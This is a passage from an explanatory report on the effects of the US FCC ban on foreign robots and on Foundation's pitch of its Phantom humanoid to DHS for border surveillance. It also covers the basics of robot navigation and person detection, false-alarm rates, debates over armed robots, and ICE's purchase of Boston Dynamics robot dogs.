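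The results fit the forecast that Chinese makers would hardly notice the ban. But they would look much the same if Unitree's American business had collapsed. Suppose US customers accounted for 13.3% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, as they did for that year as a whole:

- Total revenue was about 391 million yuan, so US sales were about 52 million and sales elsewhere about 339 million.
- If US sales had then fallen to zero, sales elsewhere would have had to grow by 96% to reach 665 million.

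Growth of 96% would be fast but not implausible for Unitree, whose total revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. Only a regional breakdown would settle the question, and it would need careful reading because the US share of Unitree's revenue was already falling before the ban.

There is little reason to expect a collapse, since the ban did not cover the products Unitree was selling. The ban's effect should grow as those models age.

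### RoboStore and the research laboratories

The clearest change inside the United States is at RoboStore, which had become the main North American distributor of Unitree's robots. Its founder, Teddy Haggerty, told Ars Technica (*US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban*, 2026) that RoboStore had sold more than 1,500 robots, including robot dogs, and worked with over 150 universities. Its customers included Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia.

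After the ban, RoboStore closed its distribution business. It now plans to build its own robots in a 66,000-square-foot plant on Long Island, which it expects to open fully in early 2027, according to Humanoid Guide's *RoboStore plans US humanoid robot production for 2027*. One is a humanoid torso on wheels that would take patients' temperature and blood oxygen readings. The other is a humanoid for universities and research organizations that need a robot that complies with US rules.

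The closure seems to be a result of American policy, with the FCC's decision as the final trigger. Ars Technica writes that the ban "accelerated" RoboStore's manufacturing plans, but the company had been considering them for about a year, and Humanoid Guide also links the faster timetable to the bills in Congress. The ban still allowed RoboStore to sell Unitree's authorized models, but it made the business less attractive because a dealer with no new models faces declining sales. RoboStore's university customers also had to consider that Congress might forbid them to spend federal money on Chinese robots.

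The factory is still only a plan. RoboStore's new manufacturing arm, Robo Inc., has 3D-printed prototypes that selected customers are testing, but it has not announced specifications or prices and is still seeking its first major outside investment. A few months is little time to finish two designs, find suppliers and start production. The robots will also need enough American parts to pass the domestic production test.

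Losing RoboStore as a distributor is more an inconvenience for laboratories than a loss of supply. RoboStore has promised to keep providing parts, repairs and upgrades for the robots it sold. Unitree's share of revenue from the United States suggests that Americans bought very roughly 3,700 of its robots in 2025 alone. That is more than twice as many as RoboStore reports selling in total, so many buyers must have used other channels. A laboratory can still buy an authorized G1 or Go2, and it can import some newer machines under the FCC's allowance for testing.

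No university or company appears to have published figures on projects that the ban delayed or stopped. This doesn't refute Stieler, who was worried about future robots. His prediction can first be properly tested when Unitree or a rival releases a much better research robot and laboratories in Europe and China buy it while American ones have to keep using the old model.

The ban could affect joint projects sooner. Su told Chan that it might interfere with cooperation between US and Chinese companies, such as Nvidia's humanoid design based on a Unitree chassis. Work on a design that uses an authorized robot can continue for now, but its developers cannot be sure that Unitree's next chassis will reach the US market.

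### Robot vacuums

TechRadar's *First drones, now robot vacuums* reported that the ban had surprised the big vacuum brands, which were asking for clarification. Schenck thought the ban could "seriously upend" the market because so many brands are foreign.

That had not happened by the autumn. On 28 September, WSOC TV's *Inside the FCC ban on foreign-made robovacs, routers and drones* (2026) cited the product-testing organization Consumer Reports as saying that many approved devices were still available, although shoppers might eventually have less choice. No published figures appear to isolate any effect of the ban on vacuum sales or prices. Any attempt to do so would have to allow for tariffs, as with drones.

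IDC had expected the ban to affect sales slowly at first. It thinks current vacuums will stay competitive through at least 2027, because American buyers care less about the newest features than Europeans or Chinese do. It expects sales to weaken more sharply within two to three years, as those models become outdated. Manufacturers may also promote wet-and-dry vacuums, which the rule does not cover.

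IDC thinks makers of household robots are unlikely to move production to the United States because their margins are thin. Husqvarna may be an exception, since it had to submit a plan for moving production there to get its lawn mowers exempted, and the cost is easier to absorb in the price of a premium lawn mower than in that of a cheap vacuum. It is not yet clear how much Husqvarna will build there.

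### Beijing's response and the September summit

On 30 July China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of distorting the market and of "unilateral bullying". It demanded that the United States withdraw the measures immediately and threatened countermeasures if it did not. The ministry also complained that the FCC had ignored China's restraint in response to earlier restrictions.

That restraint has since ended, but the ministry's tighter controls on drone exports respond to a series of FCC decisions, not just the robot ban. They most directly affect American drone makers. Similar controls on robot actuators or their magnets would hurt US humanoid companies more and make Kang's supply problem much worse.

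In September, US officials complained that China was delivering less rare earth material than it had promised in an earlier trade agreement, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The reported complaint did not link the shortfall to robots, but a shortage of rare earth magnets could hurt American robot makers regardless of what the FCC does.

Chan had expected the ban to test relations before Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington. Donald Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026) describes the main policy result as modest, a two-month extension of the trade truce due to expire in November. The two governments also started a dialogue on AI but left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Rao's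 *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (2026) mentions minor trade concessions and a Chinese pledge on student visas.

It is unclear whether the two leaders discussed robots. The ban remained in force after the meeting, since Intel still needed a waiver from it in October. Semafor had suggested in July that the ban could become a bargaining chip, because officials can grant exemptions case by case. That remains possible, as the truce extension left technology restrictions for the next round of talks. But if Washington readily trades the ban away, it will be harder to maintain that foreign robots are an unacceptable security risk.

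### Which forecasts can be scored

Some manufacturing investment that may look like a success of the ban began before it. ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA, all foreign-owned makers of industrial robots, had expanded in the United States in recent years, and Standard Bots raised $200 million for American manufacturing in June. A new robot factory in 2027 will therefore be evidence that the ban worked only if its owner would not have built it otherwise.

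The table shows how the main predictions stand in early December 2026. The prediction that many non-Chinese suppliers would probably receive exemptions comes from four sources who spoke to Reuters, as Ma reports.

| Prediction | Made by | Result so far | When a clearer test will come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm to Chinese makers | Omdia, Morningstar, Interact Analysis | Fits Unitree's growth, but its main models are still on sale | When Unitree replaces those models |
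| Large benefit to US makers | Counterpoint | No sales figures that show it | Around the end of 2028, if US mass production starts when IDC expects |
| Slower US research | Stieler | One major distributor gone, no measured delay | When a much better foreign research robot comes out |
| Robot prices could triple | OpenMind | No sign of it | When authorized models become scarce |
| US humanoid sales 41% below forecast in 2027 | IDC | Too early | Early 2028 |
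| Exemptions for many non-Chinese suppliers | Reuters' sources | One robot maker by 9 September | As the Department of War decides more applications |
| Chinese countermeasures | China's Ministry of Commerce | Came true, in response to several FCC decisions | Already scored |

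## Foundation's border robot and the robots DHS has bought

DHS has bought robot dogs, but there is no public sign that it has bought a humanoid. The humanoid border patrol in the news in August 2026 was a sales pitch from Foundation Future Industries (Foundation), a San Francisco startup. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, described the idea in a Fox News article on 16 August, 19 days after the robot ban took effect.

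### What Foundation showed DHS

Foundation told Fox that it had already demonstrated its technology to DHS officials (Picasso, *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches*, 2026). Pathak said its humanoid, the Phantom, can cross uneven ground on its own, map its surroundings and distinguish people from other obstacles. He proposed sending it to places that vehicles, drones and fixed cameras have trouble covering, where it would alert human officers to possible crossings. He also suggested using it in tunnels under the border.

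All of this comes from Foundation, which wants to sell the robot. Picasso gives no date or place for the demonstration, names none of the officials and does not describe what they saw. It is therefore unclear whether the Phantom walked on rough or flat ground, or whether somebody was steering it.

DHS replied that it had no pilots, active prime contracts or "non-contractual agreements" with Foundation. Its statement, which also appears in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), a reprint of the Fox article, neither confirms nor denies the demonstration. Its wording doesn't rule out a subcontract under another DHS supplier, though nobody has reported one. Pathak said Foundation was talking to almost every national security body and "starting to negotiate contracts", and he thought a pilot could begin "tomorrow". Both accounts can be true, since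 Foundation could be negotiating without having signed anything.

Some coverage described the pitch as a government plan. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) cited Fox for the claim that the government was looking for companies to fulfill a contract for humanoids, but Fox had not reported any such contract or request for bids.

No source appears to link the pitch to the import ban either. The Fox article does not mention the ban, and Foundation's interest in the border predates it. TIME's *March of the Machines* profiled the company in March 2026, four months before the FCC acted. A Ugandan magazine's reprint of the feature, *Rise of the AI soldiers* (The Independent, 2026), quotes Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc as saying the company was in "very close contact" with DHS about border patrols. The ban also does little to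 help Foundation sell to DHS, because it does not apply to federal purchases.

Pathak argued for the robot mainly by asking why there are still people at the border if drones and watchtowers could do everything. Border Patrol agents also stop people, question them, give first aid and take them into custody, and Pathak does not propose that the Phantom do any of those things. His argument is stronger for places that a drone cannot enter and a tower cannot see into, such as a tunnel or a steep canyon.

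### How a robot finds its way and detects people

A walking robot that navigates by itself repeats several steps many times a second:

1. Cameras, and in many robots laser scanners, measure the shape of the surroundings. Other sensors measure the robot's tilt and the angles of its joints.
2. Software compares the latest images with earlier ones to work out how far the robot has moved, and adds what it sees to a map. Engineers call this simultaneous localization and mapping.
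3. The software estimates which parts of the map the robot can walk on. This is difficult outdoors, because a camera may not distinguish firm sand from soft sand or a bush from a rock behind it.
4. A planner chooses a route and places for the feet.
5. A balance controller adjusts the motors as each foot lands, since the ground is never quite where the map puts it.

An error in an early step carries over into later ones. If the robot mistakes loose gravel for solid rock, the planner will choose a bad foothold and the balance controller will have a fraction of a second to recover.

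The Phantom MK-1, the first version, is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*, it relies mainly on cameras, and its software, built around a large language model, combines independent operation with "supervised teleoperation", in which a person can watch and take control. This is a sensible design for an early robot, but someone watching a demonstration cannot tell from the robot's movements how often the operator stepped in.

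Detecting people is a separate problem, which developers usually handle by training a neural network on many images in which people have already been marked. The network then scores each region of a new image by how likely it is to show a person, and the robot raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the robot detects more people but also raises more false alerts for cattle, deer and swaying branches.

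An ordinary camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide would show a person 1.7 meters tall as about 16 pixels high at 100 meters and about 5 pixels high at 300 meters. Five pixels is too few to reliably tell a person from a fence post. A longer lens would help but narrow the view. At night the robot would need its own light or a thermal camera, and thermal cameras work less well in the desert when the ground is about as warm as a human body.

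Even a perfect detector couldn't tell whether a person it found had just crossed the border or was a rancher, a hiker or an off-duty agent.

### What a demonstration leaves unmeasured

A demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once. A border agency would also need to know how often the robot fails, which would take a long trial with recorded results.

If failures happen at random, a robot that averages *m* kilometers between them has a probability of e^(−*d*/*m*) of walking *d* kilometers without one. A robot that fails once every 3 kilometers on average would therefore complete a 1-kilometer demonstration 72% of the time. To be 95% confident that a robot averages at least 100 kilometers between failures, DHS would have to watch it walk about 300 kilometers without a failure.

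During TIME's visit to Foundation's headquarters in February, a Phantom collapsed indoors more than once. Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* lists fall recovery among the features planned for the second version, the MK-2, so the MK-1 probably cannot get up reliably by itself. If it fell in the desert and couldn't get up, someone would have to go out and retrieve the 80 kg machine.

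**Battery life.** Pathak wants the robots to keep watch around the clock. The MK-1 does not have the battery life for extended deployments, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*, and Foundation is aiming for about six hours with the MK-2. If a robot with a six-hour battery needed an hour to walk to its post, an hour to walk back and two hours to charge, it would be at its post for four hours out of every eight. Foundation would then need two robots for each post, and more to allow for repairs, whereas a tower with a solar panel can charge in place.

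**Heat, dust and rain.** Pathak called weather resistance one of the main limits of the current Phantom, which is not waterproof. He said the MK-2 would keep out water and dust. Heat is also a concern, though the Fox article does not mention it. Summer temperatures in the Arizona desert regularly pass 40°C, the robot's motors and processors add more heat, and its battery ages faster when hot.

A robot that can handle one slope may fall on another with looser stones. A useful test would include sand, dry riverbeds, brush and rock, both by day and at night, on routes the robot's makers did not choose.

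#### False alarms

A robot that classifies nearly every object correctly can still send mostly false alarms. Foundation has published no detection or false alarm rates, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a Phantom's cameras pick up 10,000 moving objects, of which 20 are people and the rest are animals, plants in the wind and other things. If the robot detects 95% of the people and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it sends 19 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 16% of its alerts are for people.

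The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | People flagged | Other things flagged | Share of alerts that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 1 | 95% |

A demonstration would not reveal the problem. If 20 company employees and 20 other moving objects pass the robot, the same detector with the same 1% error rate will probably raise no false alarms. People make up half of the objects in that demonstration, compared with one in 500 in the example.

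Whether 16% is good enough depends on how DHS handles the alerts. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each picture could check all 119 in an hour, which seems reasonable for finding 19 people in rough country. If 100 robots each sent that many a day, checking them would take about 100 hours, or full shifts for a dozen officers. If an agent had to drive out to each alert, the system would do more harm than good. Foundation could reduce false alarms by raising the detection threshold, but the robot would then miss more people.

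### The company behind the Phantom

Pathak launched Foundation in April 2024, after his previous company, a financial technology business, went bankrupt. LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps. Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategic adviser, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called the company's Pentagon contracts "corruption in plain sight". No evidence has emerged that Eric Trump was involved in the contact with DHS, but his connection to the company is a good reason to award any contract through open competition.

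Foundation has tried the Phantom in factories as well as for military work. The company said its robots helped make more than 24,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an item about a partnership with the chip company AMD in Simplify's job listing *Chief Designer*. They probably did a small task on a busy assembly line, because Foundation had deployed only around 10 humanoids by mid-September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026).

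In March, Foundation aimed to eventually build 30,000 robots a year. By June, its target was at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027, according to *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a BBC report reprinted by Hiru News. For comparison, Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped somewhat more than 5,000 robots in 2025. Pathak told TIME that a Phantom would probably cost less than $20,000 once the company had built half a million.

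The MK-2 has also taken longer than Foundation expected. TIME reported that it was due in April, and in August Pathak was still promising it within months. On 23 November, SecurityLab's *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики* (2026), a Russian news item, described it as a machine for the harshest conditions and reported that Foundation was preparing for mass production. TIME reports that it will carry 175 pounds, whereas eWeek reports that it will carry twice the MK-1's load of about 44 pounds, or about 88.

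#### Military contracts and field trials

Reports usually value Foundation's research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force at $24 million. In February, *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the amount at $18 million or more. TIME reports that the contracts include a phase 3 award from the Small Business Innovation Research program, which allows an agency to buy the results of earlier research without a new competition. According to eWeek, the contracts pay for evaluating what humanoids could do in areas such as logistics, rather than for a robot army.

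The $24 million total is uncertain. *Killer robots are on the horizon*, a Washington Post article (Duncan, 2026), attributes it to the company. In November, Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reported that federal records and experts contradict Foundation's claims about both its contracts and its battlefield deployments. Focal News is a small local site, so its report should not be given too much weight. The discrepancy over the contracts could be innocent if Foundation quotes the most they could be worth, while federal records show what the government has committed so far. Until the contracts are published, it is safest to treat the $24 million as a company figure.

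The field trials are just as poorly documented. Two Phantoms went to Ukraine in February 2026, at first to support reconnaissance near the front. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions* relies on TIME, so it is not independent confirmation. In April Pathak told Semafor, in *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*, that Foundation wanted to "validate this year and scale next year". Foundation does not appear to have published how far the robots walked in Ukraine, how often they broke down or whether soldiers found them useful. DHS would need this information most, because a front line is at least as hard on a robot as a desert.

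#### Where the Phantom is made

Foundation is based in San Francisco, but there appears to be no public information on where it assembles the Phantom or buys the motors, gears, magnets and batteries. The only supplier known by name is AMD, whose processors Foundation plans to use in the MK-2. AMD is American, but other companies manufacture its chips, so the origin of the processors is also unclear.

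It is therefore impossible to tell whether the Phantom would pass the FCC's domestic-content test. DHS could buy the robot whether or not it passes, so a security official worried about Chinese components would have to ask Foundation for a parts list.

### Weapons and human control

Pathak told Fox that Foundation would arm its border robots if the federal government asked. He said that in the near future the robots would not make enforcement decisions on their own. They would "detect and then flag", and a human would decide what to do next.

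This division of labor is reasonable for surveillance and resembles how agents already use cameras and ground sensors. But this is only Foundation's present plan, and it does not rule anything out for later. Speaking to Duncan about armed robots in general, Pathak imagined reducing human involvement when speed is essential, such as when a robot could save lives but has less than a minute to act. He also dismissed "arbitrary lines" on the use of the technology. LeBlanc wants the Phantom to be able to use any weapon that a person can.

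Foundation is already working toward armed robots. In May it released a video of a Phantom loading a mortar, and the planned MK-2 has wrists meant to help it fire weapons. Pathak told the BBC that the US military pilot covers only handling weapons, while the testing in Ukraine includes weaponization. Boston Dynamics and five other robot companies pledged in 2022 not to arm their machines.

The critics TIME interviewed were mainly concerned with war. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School objects to delegating life-and-death decisions to a machine. Peter Asaro, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that robots are not moral or legal agents and will never understand what their actions mean. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities says the temptation to remove people from the process is very strong once a machine can operate without them.

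Kavanagh's argument is the one that best applies to the border. An officer who receives 119 alerts, most of them false, may start dismissing them without checking properly. If the alerts are nearly always right, the officer may start approving them just as carelessly. In either case a person formally decides but adds little judgment, which matters much more if the robot is armed.

The Pentagon's policy on human responsibility for the use of force does not apply to the Border Patrol, which is part of DHS. The Pentagon is also rewriting that policy. An armed border robot would need rules from DHS, and there is no sign that the department has begun to write any.

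### The robot dogs DHS has tested and bought

DHS had tried legged robots at the border four years before Foundation's pitch. In early 2022 its research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, reported on trials of robot dogs from Ghost Robotics, the American company whose Vision 60 later turned out to have serious security flaws. *Us robot dogs border patrol dhs tests ghost robotics*, techyes' copy of a report by The Verge, describes tests in several surveillance roles. DHS called the trials "successful" and planned to continue the work, but gave no date for putting the robots into regular service.

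No such regular service appears to have followed. In December 2023, Axios' *Robo dogs and AI inspectors might be coming to the border* still described robot dogs as a future possibility, and the contract that prompted the article was for software to scan vehicles and cargo. *Department of Homeland Security to use robot dogs in raids* (Morris, 2024) reports that DHS presented its own four-legged robot, NEO, at a border security trade show in 2024 and planned to use it in raids. A demonstration that DHS has not confirmed is weak evidence that humanoids will be at the border soon, since even a trial that DHS judged a success does not appear to have put robots on patrol.

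The Secret Service, which is part of DHS, was also using a robot dog, Boston Dynamics' Spot, to patrol Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in November 2024. Outside the federal government, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, according to *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025).

#### ICE's contract for Spot

Eleven days after the Fox article, on 27 August, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a plan to buy Spots. 404 Media's *ICE plans to spends millions on Boston Dynamics dog robots* broke the news the next day. ICE wanted a remotely operated robot to inspect dangerous, confined or unstable places before sending people in. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) gives the details of the entry in the department's purchasing forecast:

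- ICE expected to spend between $1 million and $2 million.
- It did not intend to hold a competition, and planned to use a simplified procedure for commercial products.
- It expected to request an offer on 4 September and finish the work in April 2027.
- The place of performance was Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia.

At that stage the purchase was only a forecast. On 28 August ICE also posted a market-research notice for "quadruped unmanned ground vehicles", with no guarantee of an order, as Caldwell reported in *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (2026). She cites an NBC News figure of at least $2 million, but the forecast gave $2 million as the upper limit.

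*New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reported on 29 September that the forecast had become a contract for ICE to start using Spot in places that could be hazardous to people, such as tunnels at the southwest border. The planned budget would buy 13 to 26 robots at a list price of about $75,000, or 10 to 20 at the $100,000 in Kelly's headline. ICE could buy fewer in either case after paying for accessories and support.

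The choice of Fort Benning puzzled The Next Web because the base is nowhere near the border. A likely explanation is that ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs is there, according to another purchase record, HigherGov's *Delivery Order 70CMSW26FR0000014*. The robots may be going first to the people who test equipment and train officers.

This differs from the border patrol Pathak describes. ICE mainly investigates and makes arrests inside the country, while the Border Patrol, a separate DHS agency, patrols the border between official crossings. A Spot that an operator drives into a tunnel for an hour does not need to walk for days without failing or pick out 20 people among 10,000 moving objects, and the operator is nearby if it gets stuck.

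Tunnels are the only use that both Pathak and ICE have mentioned, and Spot, the robot dog, has clear advantages there. It is lower than a Phantom and steadier on four legs, and Boston Dynamics has sold it commercially since 2020. A humanoid's hands would be useful for moving things or opening hatches, but Spot can carry an arm, and surveillance doesn't require hands. Foundation would have to explain why DHS should buy a two-legged robot for work that is mostly surveillance.

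#### Objections to ICE's robots

Civil liberties groups objected to the Spot purchase more directly than to Foundation's pitch, probably because ICE had the money and a supplier. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said "the last thing ICE needs is a camera-equipped canine that can open doors". He wants Congress to restrain the agency's spending. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked ICE to explain how the robots would work without violating people's rights. Privacy advocates also want to know how long ICE will keep the recordings and whether it will use facial recognition.

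ICE says that Spot is a safety tool and will not replace officers or their judgment. *ICE To Spend $2 Million On Strange New Kind Of K-9 Unit* (Berkemeyer) reports that a senior DHS official told NBC News the robots would not make arrests. Neither statement addresses surveillance, and a robot can collect video inside someone's home whether or not it replaces an officer. *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (Barr, 2026) reports that ICE's notice covers wider uses, including border and infrastructure security.

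Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will not work with those who break privacy and civil rights laws. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that this would help anyone in the field. He told FedScoop that if agents used robot dogs to corral migrants, the practical checks would be the operator's restraint and any later lawsuit or inquiry, because the manufacturer could not step in at that moment. He is right about that, though the company could later refuse to sell ICE more robots. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reports that the company did not tell the Boston radio station WBUR what it would do about a violation.

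One of the company's terms is easier to check because it requires American police and public safety customers to adopt and publish a policy on how they use Spot before they start. If Boston Dynamics holds ICE to that, the agency will have to state in writing how it handles recordings and facial recognition before it sends the first robot into a tunnel.
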